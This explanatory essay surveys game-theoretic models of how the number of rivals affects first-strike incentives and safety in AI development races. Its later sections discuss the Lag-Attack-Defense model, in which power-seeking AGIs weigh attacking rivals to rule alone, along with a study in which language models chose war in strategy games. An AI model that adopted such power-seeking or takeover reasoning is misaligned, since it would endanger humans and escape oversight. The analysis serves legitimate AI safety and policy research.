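If d is $2 and λ is $1, a player gains 50 cents by defecting in a group of two, $1 in a group of three and $1.90 in a group of thirty. The total harm to the group is the same each time, but the defector bears a smaller share of it in a larger group. This might matter in an AI race, where a careless developer shares the danger with everyone else. In the strike game, though, a lone striker gains W − v whatever N is.

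Since group size can change the stakes in this way, an experiment has to hold the stakes constant to isolate the effect of size. Hamburger, Guyer and Fox (1975), in *Group Size and Cooperation*, set payoffs so that choices had the same expected monetary value in groups of three and groups of seven. The groups of three cooperated markedly more.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) contains the best-known argument that large groups serve their common interests badly. A member of a large group gets only a small share of the benefit from his contribution, and others might not notice if he contributes nothing, so he has a reason to leave the work to someone else. Olson recognised exceptions. One member may gain enough to provide the whole benefit alone, and a group can offer its members private rewards or punish those who do not contribute. Schelling's lighthouse is another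 exception, because extra users do not reduce its value and can help pay for it.

Olson's argument applies better to the cost of keeping the peace than to the decision to strike. If ten owners would all benefit from inspections that could reveal a secret build-up, each might hope that the other nine would pay for them. A large state, however, might value the inspections enough to pay for them all. The argument does not explain why a player would strike, because a player that strikes ends the peace and so cannot enjoy it while leaving restraint to others.

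The calculations for the strike game assume that one successful strike defeats every other player, however many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple many-player prisoner's dilemma with a similar feature, in which one defector is enough to leave every cooperator with the worst payoff, but notes that probably few real situations have this structure. A first strike would have it only if an attacker could disable ninety-nine rivals as reliably as one. If each rival had to be defeated separately, adding players would add possible attackers but also make each attack less likely to succeed.

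## What do models of AI races find when more developers enter?

Researchers have modelled the effect of extra competitors mostly in races to build AI, where the harm comes from an accident rather than an attack. These races resemble the strike game in that the winner takes most of the gain and one reckless player can do serious harm to the rest. But developers in a race choose how much safety to maintain, whereas players in the strike game choose only whether to strike. A careless winner of a race may also destroy itself along with its rivals. Results differ on whether extra developers add to the danger, largely because the models rest on different assumptions about who causes the harm and who bears it.

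### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race among n teams. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level z between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − z, builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability z and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's safety level matters.

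A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When μ is small, a team can overtake most rivals by giving up a little safety.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this close to the real situation, since organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. All teams choose the same z, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth ez. The cut harms the team only if it would have won anyway, so the expected cost is ε/n. Gain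 and cost balance at

z = μ/(en),

which makes the risk of disaster 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. The benefit of cutting a corner is the same for any n, but the expected cost falls as teams join, because each team is less likely to be the one that builds the unsafe AI.

Now let each team know its own capability but nobody else's. A team with capability c chooses safety c/a, up to a maximum of 1, where a = en − e + 1. The risk is

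1 − nμ/((n + 1)a) if μ is below a, and aⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To catch a leader that chooses z, the second team would have to cut its own safety to z − Δ. Winning would then be worth z − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)z, so it has no reason to compete as long as z is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller. The risk is

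1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e,

and otherwise the same expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

The table applies these formulas to two teams and five teams, with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

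When μ is 1, five teams are more dangerous than two, regardless of what the teams know. When μ is 5 and teams know only their own capability, five are safer than two because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. At this enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. If e is 1, the threshold is about 7.3.

Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams certainly make things worse at low μ, but their formula for private knowledge has a small exception when enmity (e) is very low. With e = 0.1 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 39.4% with two teams to 37.5% with three, then rises to 40.5% with five. In the other two information conditions, extra teams never reduce the risk.

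*Racing to the Precipice* recommends encouraging teams to merge. Splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's abilities. Lower enmity also reduces the risk, and the paper suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and joining projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise to share the winner's profits.

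### What rivals know about one another

The teams in this model are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. Knowing only their own capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing everyone's, depending on the model's other parameters, as the table shows. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The average gap between the two best teams is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five, so adding teams gives the leader a closer rival on average and less room for caution.

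This depends on the assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race in which a lead raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to get ahead. The second effect is stronger only when small leads are highly decisive. When the outcome depends more on chance, knowing each other's capabilities can make both states safer.

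Whether a closer rival is more dangerous depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so closing the gap creates the danger. When hostility is high, a wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow one.

Knowing a rival's capabilities can also help firms sustain restraint when they choose repeatedly, which models with a single choice of safety level leave out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern of restraint, the firm in front goes a certain distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while a firm that is behind always races. This restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can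 hide their capabilities. In a standoff between armed players, openness could likewise calm a player who overestimates a rival's preparations, but it could also let a player see that it is far enough ahead to strike safely.

### A race for one large prize

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race with many development rounds. In each round, teams share a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish the last round gets a much larger prize, B. Taking safety precautions reduces a team's payoff in every round. An unsafe team avoids this loss and works g times as fast, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. The chance of a setback rises with the share of rounds in which the team ignored safety. Inspectors may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing from the market in that round.

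Each team follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team starts out safe and stays safe only if everyone in its group was safe in the previous round. In the model, teams tend to copy more successful teams, with occasional errors, instead of calculating their best choice. Han and his co-authors work out which strategy becomes common.

In the early regime, the finish is close and the final prize matters far more than the market along the way. If unsafe teams work g times as fast as safe ones, teams do better as a group by being safe when an always-unsafe team's risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/g. But with two teams in each race, imitation favours safety only when that risk is above 1 − 1/(3g). For g = 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between these limits, the teams would be better off safe but end up unsafe.

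The supplement extends this to n teams. The first limit doesn't change, but the second becomes

1 − 1/(nHₙg), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

With five teams it is 94%, so the range in which imitation leads teams to a worse outcome is much wider. The formula comes from averaging each strategy's payoff over every possible number of unsafe teams. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if all the others are safe too, while an unsafe team always has a chance of winning it. Conditional safety does no better here than constant safety, because a team that waits one round before copying an unsafe rival has already fallen behind.

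If we ignore what teams earn from the market during the race, the payoffs are the same as in the strike game, with safe development corresponding to holding and unsafe development to striking. When everyone is safe, each team expects B/n, which corresponds to v. When anyone is unsafe, the safe teams get nothing and the unsafe teams split a prize corresponding to W. This prize is B multiplied by g, which accounts for their finishing sooner, and by their chance of avoiding a setback.

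Suppose g is 1.5 and an unsafe team has an 85% risk of a setback, so W is 0.225B. With two teams, v is 0.5B, so each team does best to develop safely if the other does, and imitation also favours safety. With five teams, v falls to 0.2B, which is less than W. Unsafe development is then dominant, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

In the late regime, the final prize is so distant that teams care mainly about the market. Let b be 6, the cost of safety 1, and the chance of inspection 0. With two teams, each earns 2 per round if both are safe, or 3 before setbacks if both are unsafe, so safety is better for the group when the risk of a setback is above 33%. With five teams, each earns 0.2 if all are safe or 1.2 if all are unsafe, and that threshold rises to 83%. Imitation nevertheless favours conditionally safe teams over unsafe ones whenever the risk is above 17%, for either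 number of teams, so it can favour safety even where the group would earn more by being unsafe. The recommendation from the model in the late regime is therefore often more risk-taking, especially when there are many teams. This recommendation does not account for accidents that harm the public, because the model includes only the developers' payoffs.

Han and his co-authors also let a setback destroy part of the safe teams' earnings. In the early regime this changes neither limit, because a safe team facing an unsafe one has already lost the only prize that matters. Experimenters have since had people and language models play races of this kind, including an n-player version in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

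### Why two competitors might be the worst number

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that extra competitors make players more careful. Each player in his model chooses how loosely to restrict a dangerous technology, such as the atomic bomb, which some Manhattan Project scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in a later contest. But if the loosest player passes an unknown threshold, a catastrophe gives every player a payoff of −1. Otherwise, the winner of the contest gets u and the others get 0.

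The most reckless player alone sets the risk, so a player who is more careful than some rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any stable outcome where players don't randomise, all of them are therefore equally reckless. Complete recklessness by everyone is always stable. Safer outcomes may be stable too, and how safe they can be depends only on the player who values winning most.

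For the safest outcome, Polborn works out an example in which the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. The probability of catastrophe is

1 / (1 + n(n + u)/((n − 1)αu)),

where α measures how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning. If u is 0.1 and α is 3, the formula gives 6.7% for two players and 2.6% for ten. If α is 30, it gives 42% and 21%. Each player fears its own death just as much however many others would die with it. But a player with nine rivals gains less from a small increase in strength than a player with one, since it probably won't win either way.

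The formula tests only whether a player would gain by being slightly more reckless. In a large group, a player can do better by being much more reckless than everyone else. Allowing for increases of any size raises the risk with ten players from 2.6% to 3.4% when α is 3, and from 21% to 34% when α is 30. The risk is still highest with two players, but adding more reduces it considerably less than the formula suggests.

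The result also assumes that newcomers value winning no more than the existing players do. If α is 3 and a third player who values winning at 0.5 joins two who value it at 0.1, the risk rises from 6.7% to about 22%. A reckless newcomer has a similar effect in the strike game.

### Who bears the risk

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors found the opposite effect in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of those resources to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to bring disaster when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor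 speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

Tan describes a similar trap with two players and says it persists with more. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, the number of firms helps determine whether the trap exists and whether limits on computing power would help. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but with fewer firms than the critical number, it can reduce the risk of disaster because firms put some of the extra resources into safety.

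The most detailed account of how these incentives combine comes from Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Labs choose how much computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, and a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. The model asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. With n labs, the required reduction is

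nr + κ(n − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A common rule for all labs would require only r.

With the numbers Gan chooses, the required reduction is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two labs use 11% of their computing power for capability research and run a 53% risk of catastrophe. Three labs use 50% and run a 75% risk. Four or five labs use as much as the model allows and run an 81% risk. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that three labs use 50%.

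Of the 8.3% with three labs, 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize and 0.5 from each lab ignoring part of the hazard its speed creates. But the two effects reinforce each other, so if each lab counted the whole of its own hazard while still competing for the prize, the required reduction would fall to 2.75% and the risk to 33%.

Gan's main version assumes that adding labs doesn't by itself raise the industry's total hazard, so each lab contributes less of it as others join. When he instead fixes the hazard that each lab adds, an extra lab no longer reduces the part of the harm that each lab takes into account. The contest's contribution then peaks at three labs, because later entrants reduce the prize's share of the industry's value. Individual labs may slow down after that, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five labs, because a catastrophe can begin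 in more places.

A smaller chance of winning can make developers either more or less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team that will probably lose risks little by being reckless. In Polborn's model, a loser can cause the catastrophe too, so a player risks just as much by being reckless when it is unlikely to win, but a small advantage helps it less.

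In the base strike game, a lone striker's gain does not depend on its chance of winning, how close its rivals are, or the harm it does to others. Adding players would increase that gain if it reduced v, as it does in the early regime of Han and his co-authors. Suppose peace is worth 20 in total, shared equally, and W is 8. With two players, v is 10 and peace is stable, but with three, v falls to about 6.7 and striking becomes dominant.

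## When does having more rivals make a first strike less attractive?

The base strike game lets one strike defeat everyone. Suppose instead that a strike disables each rival with chance s, independently of the rest, and that any survivor ruins the attacker, who then gets 0. A player who strikes while everyone else holds must disable all N − 1 rivals, so a lone strike is worth, on average,

s^(N−1) W.

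Suppose W is 100, v is 40 and s is 0.9. A lone strike is then worth 90 with two players and 43 with nine, both more than the 40 from peace. With ten players it is worth 38.7, so a player who expects the others not to strike should not strike either.

The number of players needed for this depends heavily on s. Three are enough if s is 0.5, but 93 are needed if s is 0.99. A modest improvement in weapons can therefore cancel the protection provided by dozens of extra rivals.

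Extra rivals can also weaken the motive of fear. Suppose a player thinks each rival will hold with probability q, and expects to get nothing if any of them strikes. Holding is worth q^(N−1) v. Striking is worth at most s^(N−1) W, even for a player who always manages to strike first. Holding is therefore better whenever q is above

s × (W/v)^(1/(N−1)).

With s at 0.9, this limit is 0.996 for ten players, 0.95 for eighteen and 0.91 for a hundred. It falls towards s as players join, whereas in the base game the trust needed in each rival to keep the peace rose towards certainty. With eighteen players and q at 0.95, the chance that all seventeen rivals will hold is only 42%, but a player should still hold because its own strike would have only a 17% chance of disabling them all.

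These figures assume that all players are equally good at attacking. If nine of the ten have an s of 0.9 and the tenth has 0.95, a lone strike is worth 63 to the tenth player, and peace is no longer stable. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly conjectures that peace between humans and AGIs probably requires every AGI to lack an incentive to seize power.

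The protective effect of extra rivals cannot appear in games where one attack defeats everyone. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), language models chose between attack and restraint, and war broke out in 65% of two-player games and 81.3% of three-player games. The instructions ranked being the only attacker as the best outcome in both versions, so the third player added a threat without making victory harder.

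### When peace divides a fixed total

So far v has stayed at 40 however many players there are. If peace instead divides a fixed total equal to W, each player's v is W/N, and the ratio of a lone strike's value to that of peace is

N s^(N−1).

A lone strike is better than peace when this ratio is above 1. The table gives the ratio for three values of s. The last column is for an attack method that has a 90% chance of working on all rivals at once and otherwise works on none.

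| N | s = 0.7 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.99 | One method for all, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 2.7 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| 35 | below 0.01 | 0.97 | 24.9 | 31.5 |

Each added player reduces everyone's share under peace but also makes a complete victory less likely. At first the smaller share has the larger effect. When s is 0.9, the ratio of a lone striker's expected payoff to its peaceful share rises until there are nine players, is the same with ten, and then falls, dropping below 1 at 35 players. The absolute gain from striking peaks earlier, at four players. If W is 100, a lone striker's expected gain over peace is 48 with four players but only 29 with ten.

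War might also destroy part of what the players are fighting over. If the winner gets only half of what peace would have divided, the ratios halve. With s at 0.9, peace is then stable with two players, unstable with three to 24, and stable again from 25. Herd's view that small numbers are safer fits the change from two players to three or more. Among a handful of AGI owners who can each disable any one rival with 90% reliability, a new owner makes striking more tempting.

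### When one method works on everyone

Attacks on different rivals may succeed or fail together. If all players depend on the same software, a single flaw could expose all of them. In the extreme case, an attack works on every rival with probability s and on none otherwise. A lone strike is then worth sW for any N, and the ratio is sN, which rises as players are added. With v fixed at 40, striking is worth 90 whether there is one rival or 99.

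Even a small chance of finding a universal method, one that disables all rivals at once, can keep a first strike attractive as players are added. Suppose the attacker has a 10% chance of finding one and must otherwise disable each rival separately, with s at 0.9. If peace divides a total equal to W, the ratio of the expected payoff from attacking to the payoff from peace is about 4.5 with ten players, 4.3 with thirty and 10 with a hundred, and it never falls below 1.

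Computer security experts have long worried about this kind of shared weakness, which they call monoculture. *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope* (2005), an article in the computing magazine ;login:, reported that perhaps 30% of the laptops at security conferences were Macs and 35% ran versions of Linux. With that mixture, one failure had almost no chance of spreading to everyone. The article also gave the case for uniformity, which is that identical machines let people manage risk consistently.

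AI systems may be less varied than the number of developers suggests. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But these correlations partly reflect the questions, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction even if they reason independently.

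Neither result measures whether one attack would work against several developers. Two developers could use similar models but have different networks, backup sites and command arrangements. They could also use different models in data centres that depend on the same power supply.

### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Treating success as a fixed chance leaves out timing. Timing is central to a model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several. The AGIs in their model pursue their own goals and want power, whereas Herd's follow an owner's orders, but an owner would face the same timing problem.

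In the two-agent version, a leader tries to attack and a laggard tries to defend itself. Both first go through a "takeoff", which ends when the AGI is free to act and able to plan an attack or defence. The laggard's takeoff begins a time LT after the leader's. An attack takes a time AT to plan and carry out, and a defence takes DT. Takeoff lasts equally long for both, so it cancels out, and the attack succeeds if

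AT < DT + LT.

In one example, the leader needs 100 time units to attack (AT), the laggard needs 50 to build a defence (DT), and the laggard takes off 51 units after the leader (LT). If the units are days, the attack comes on day 100 after the leader's takeoff and the defence would have been ready on day 101, so the leader wins. If scarce resources made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack would come on day 150, but the defence would be ready on day 126. A laggard that needs as long to build a defence as the leader needs to attack still loses, because it starts later.

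Nobody knows the real times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to work with probabilities. The leader is sure to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects the lag to last months, the attack to take days and the defence to take about half as long as the attack might put the probability that at least one of these conditions holds at 0.92. If the times are normally distributed and average 60 for the lag, 6 for attack and 3 for defence, the leader is almost certain to win. If the averages are 15, 30 and 3, its chance of winning is about 0.3%.

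More AGI projects would probably shorten the lag by filling the gaps between leader and laggard. In the first example, a new project that reduced the lag from 51 days to 40 would have its defence ready on day 90, before the attack. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a closer rival can make the leader less careful, but here it makes the leader's attack less likely to succeed.

An AGI might also decide not to attack. If p is its chance of victory, it attacks when

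p × (value of victory) + (1 − p) × (value of a failed attack) > (value of not attacking).

If winning is worth 100 to an AGI, a failed attack 0 and not attacking 40, the AGI attacks if its probability of winning, p, is above 0.4. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein emphasise how much an AGI would lose by failing, because one that loses nothing should attack if it has any chance of winning.

This also changes the earlier calculation for N players. If a failed attacker keeps 30 instead of losing everything, a lone strike beats peace whenever p is above one seventh. With s at 0.9 and v fixed at 40, that holds for up to 19 players, compared with nine before. If a failed attacker did as well as it would have done in peace, no number of rivals would deter it. Extra rivals therefore deter a first strike only if the survivors are able and willing to punish a failed attacker.

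### Why more agents might favour defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AGI choose whether to attack, defend or pursue other goals. They think a failed attack leaves a known leader about as well off as a successful defence, so the leader will usually still attack. A known laggard will usually defend, because the leader could disable it before its own attack was ready.

An AGI that doesn't know whether it leads has less reason to attack, because it is less likely to win and more likely to be attacked before it can strike. Adding agents strengthens both effects. An attacker must beat every rival to rule alone, and it may have to split its resources, which makes each attack slower. Each agent also faces more possible attackers, so it has more reason to defend itself.

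Suppose several AGIs start within 40 days of one another, and each is equally likely to have started first. An attack takes 100 days to prepare and a defence takes 50, and each AGI can prepare only one of them. Victory is worth 100, a successful defence 40, a failed attack 30 and being disabled 0. With two AGIs, if one attacks, the other can expect 50 from attacking, because it has an even chance of having started first, and 40 from defending. If one defends, the other gets 30 from attacking and 40 from defending. Each does better by matching the other's choice, so this is an assurance game.

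With three AGIs, attacking is worth 33 if both others attack and at most 30 if either defends. Defending is worth 40 whatever the others do, so it is now the dominant strategy. In this example, a third player makes attacking less attractive even to an AGI that expects the others to attack.

The result depends on late starters being able to protect themselves in time. If the second AGI starts 51 days after the first, its defence is a day too late. When all the others attack, an AGI survives only if it started first, whether it attacks or defends. Attacking is then better for any number of AGIs, because it might bring victory. If all the others defend, defending is better only when there are at least eight AGIs.

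Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that each new defender adds another timing condition for the attacker to meet. But if all rivals are equally quick to defend and to attack, a leader that can beat the second AGI can also beat those that started later. Extra defenders then make victory harder only if they shorten the lag or force the attacker to divide its resources. They matter more if they have different weaknesses, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making AGIs more varied.

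### One round, no bargaining and perfect defences

In the model, each AGI acts in only one round. With more rounds, an attacker that survived a failed strike could try again. With twenty players and s at 0.9, a single attempt has a 13.5% chance of disabling every rival. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 52% if rivals did nothing in between. But rivals could use that time to repair their defences, so a second round does not necessarily favour the attacker.

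In the model, a completed defence works permanently against every attacker. That is hard to believe when systems keep improving, because an AGI could finish its own defence and then spend years looking for a way around everyone else's. Defences can also help an attacker by protecting it from retaliation.

*First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, a study of nuclear defences after the Cold War, found that small to medium defences in the United States and Russia gave those two countries more incentive to strike first but gave other nuclear powers less. Overall, these defences made a world of several nuclear powers more stable, whereas similar defences usually reduced stability when there were only two. This supports the idea that defence can work better with more players, although the best-defended players may become more dangerous.

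Cioffi-Revilla (2024) argues in *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers* that no levels of armament can support stable deterrence among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances. This is hard to reconcile with any general rule that more rivals bring safety, and it suggests that how players group together can matter more than how many there are.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that AGIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. They argue that a laggard has little reason to make concessions, because concessions would strengthen the leader without stopping it from attacking later. If AGIs could make and keep bargains, several would be more likely to survive, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion that several AGIs can coexist. But this would not show that extra AGIs help, since each newcomer would also have to accept and keep the bargain.

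### Fewer victories or fewer attacks

Lowering the chance that one AGI defeats all the others doesn't necessarily lower the chance of war, because the Lag-Attack-Defense model counts a failed attack as an outcome in which several powers survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think outcomes with several survivors are safer for humanity, partly because some of the surviving AGIs might share human values, but they admit that humans could be casualties of a long conflict between AGIs.

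They are also cautious about recommending more AGI projects. More projects would make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AGIs, and harder to detect and disable dangerous ones. Greater variety among AGIs could also make alignment harder, because a method that works on one kind might not work on another. They are therefore more confident in making a failed attack worse for the attacker and in keeping AGIs unsure of their rivals' capabilities.

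The total risk of a deliberate attack depends on how quickly each player's willingness to strike falls as others join. Two players who each have a 10% chance of striking create a 19% risk of an attack. With ten players, each one's chance would have to fall to about 2.1% to keep the total risk the same. Brito and Intriligator (1996) made this point about nuclear weapons in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*. Showing that each country becomes less likely to start a war is not enough, because the size of the change matters, and most models in economics and political science cannot predict it. They thought that new nuclear powers would probably affect the risk of war mainly through accidents and other unintended acts. A lower expected payoff from striking does little to prevent those.

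## What do the players who were not attacked do?

In the base strike game, a first strike leaves nobody able to respond. Players can respond if the strike misses someone, or if the aggressor attacks one rival and leaves the others for later. Only the victim can respond in a two-player game, but with three or more players there may also be bystanders, and an attack that would have defeated the victim can fail if they step in.

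One reader of Herd's post thought that having more players was safer, because an aggressor faces a natural coalition of everyone who wants to survive and has no wish to dominate, and each new peaceful player adds to it. The reader also thought a larger coalition would have more people watching for threats, just as open-source software has many programmers who can spot malicious code, but admitted that something hidden in the physical world would be harder to find.

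Herd accepted that adding players might strengthen nuclear deterrence, since more of them might retaliate. But he thought the number of players mattered little even with nuclear weapons, because an attacker can already expect ruinous retaliation. He thought it would matter less with AGI, because an attack might be too subtle to guarantee retaliation. The owner of a powerful AGI could also do without allies and trading partners, so he would lose little by making enemies of everyone. Herd thought the important question was whether the aggressor could hide its preparations. The reader suggested that rival AGI teams could do much of the monitoring, and Herd agreed that universal surveillance might prevent hostile attempts indefinitely.

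That exchange leaves open whether bystanders who noticed an attack in time would do anything about it.

### Three-way duels

Game theorists have studied a small version of this problem as the truel, a duel with three people. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, give an example in which A always hits, B hits 80% of the time and C hits 50% of the time. Each turn, a randomly chosen survivor picks a target and fires. The truel ends when one player is left.

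Each player does best to aim at the more accurate of its two opponents. The choice of target matters only if the shot hits, because the shooter must then fight the remaining opponent and would rather face the less accurate one. A therefore aims at B, while B and C both aim at A.

A scores the first hit with probability 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.5), or about 43%, then faces C and wins two thirds of the time. If B or C hits first, A is eliminated, and B wins the remaining duel about 62% of the time. The table compares these results with those of a truel in which everyone picks targets at random.

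| Player | Accuracy | Chance of winning, random targets | Chance of winning, stronger target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 43% | 29% |
| B | 80% | 35% | 35% |
| C | 50% | 22% | 36% |

Their separate interests lead B and C to act as something like a coalition against A, though they have made no pact. With N players, the other N − 1 all aim at the best shot, whose chance of survival falls as N grows. Amengual and Toral simulated larger contests with accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With four players, those with an accuracy of about 45% won most often, and this winning accuracy moved towards zero as players were added. A leading AGI owner could likewise become everyone's first target without having threatened anyone, and would then have a reason to strike early.

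A weak player may do better still by staying out of the fight. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* compares two firing rules for players with accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%. When each shooter is picked at random, the weakest player wins 37% of the time. When the players fire in a fixed rotation, the weakest deliberately misses until one of the others is eliminated, then takes the first shot in the final duel, and wins 48% of the time. Martin Shubik argued that a weaker country could similarly benefit from a conflict between two stronger ones.

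*Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* recounts Shubik's argument and constructs an exception, in which the two better shots move before the weakest. Everyone gets nothing from a truce, so if the first two hold fire, the weakest has to shoot at one of them. With the right mixture of threats, the strongest player then has the best chance of surviving.

### When nobody shoots

Suppose three perfect shots have one bullet each and fire in turn. If the first player kills one opponent, the other will kill him, so he fires into the air and lets the other two fight. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) gives this example when describing a 1997 article by Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams. They also found that all three may survive when ammunition is unlimited, because nobody wants to kill one rival and become the other's next target. The presence of a third player therefore deters any two from shooting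 each other.

This protection depends on how the game ends. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, study perfect shots who want first to survive and then to have as few surviving rivals as possible. If the players know how many rounds there will be, all three holding fire throughout is never an equilibrium. In a last round with simultaneous shots, a player who expects the others to hold fire can remove one of them without risking retaliation. If there are several such rounds, nobody survives in equilibrium. Holding fire can be stable in these simultaneous truels if the players can enforce an agreement. *Backward induction is not robust* finds that players may also hold fire throughout when the number of rounds has no fixed limit, even if the truel is certain to end eventually.

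The truel is a good comparison for AGI owners only if an attacker cannot disable all its rivals at once. A gunman in a truel hits one person at a time, so someone is always left to punish him, which gives him a reason not to shoot. An AGI owner that could disable every rival in one strike would not have that reason, but one whose strike would probably leave a capable survivor is in a situation closer to a truel.

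### Counting the possible coalitions

Air University's *The problem with three great power competition deterrence* applies the truel to three nuclear powers. But countries can also attack together or defend one another, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with more players. Two powers allow only two cases, one for each possible attacker. Five powers can be divided into attackers and victims in 30 ways, or in 180 ways if some may stay out.

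In *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, Best and Bracken (1995) measured the incentives of all the major nuclear countries, in all possible coalitions, to refrain from a pre-emptive attack. They combined each side's offensive weapons, the part of its arsenal that an enemy could destroy, its defences, and the national assets at stake.

Their finding that modest American and Russian defences make a world of several nuclear powers more stable is therefore about the combined effect over all coalitions. The defences gave the other countries less reason to strike, probably because a small arsenal can do less damage to a defended country.

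However, a combined measure can improve even as the most dangerous coalition becomes more willing to attack. How reassuring the result is depends on which coalitions are likely to form.

### Taking rivals one at a time

An aggressor may avoid facing a coalition by attacking its rivals one at a time. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models one attacker and two potential victims. Only the attacker knows what it would gain by conquering each, but everyone knows that the first victim is the more tempting target. If the first victim fights, the second sees this and decides whether to join. For each victim, fighting together is better than surrendering, but surrendering is better than fighting alone, so the first victim resists only if it expects help.

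If the bystander knew it would be attacked next, it would help the first victim, and the first victim would expect this help and fight. The attacker can conquer both without a fight only if the bystander thinks the first attack may not concern it.

Suppose a bystander and the victim still lose 20% of the time if they fight together, and fighting does each of them 40% as much harm as being conquered. The bystander's expected harm from joining is then 60% of the harm from conquest, so it stays out if it thinks its chance of being conquered next is below 60%.

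Now suppose the attacker's gains from the two victims are independent draws from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the larger belongs to the first victim. If each attack costs the attacker c, a bystander that expects the first victim to surrender estimates

φ = (1 − c)/(1 + c).

When an attack subtracts 0.1 from the attacker's payoff, φ is 0.82 and the bystander joins. When it subtracts 0.5, φ is only 0.33, because the attacker must have had a strong reason to accept such a loss, and that reason may apply only to the first victim. The bystander therefore stays out, and the first victim surrenders.

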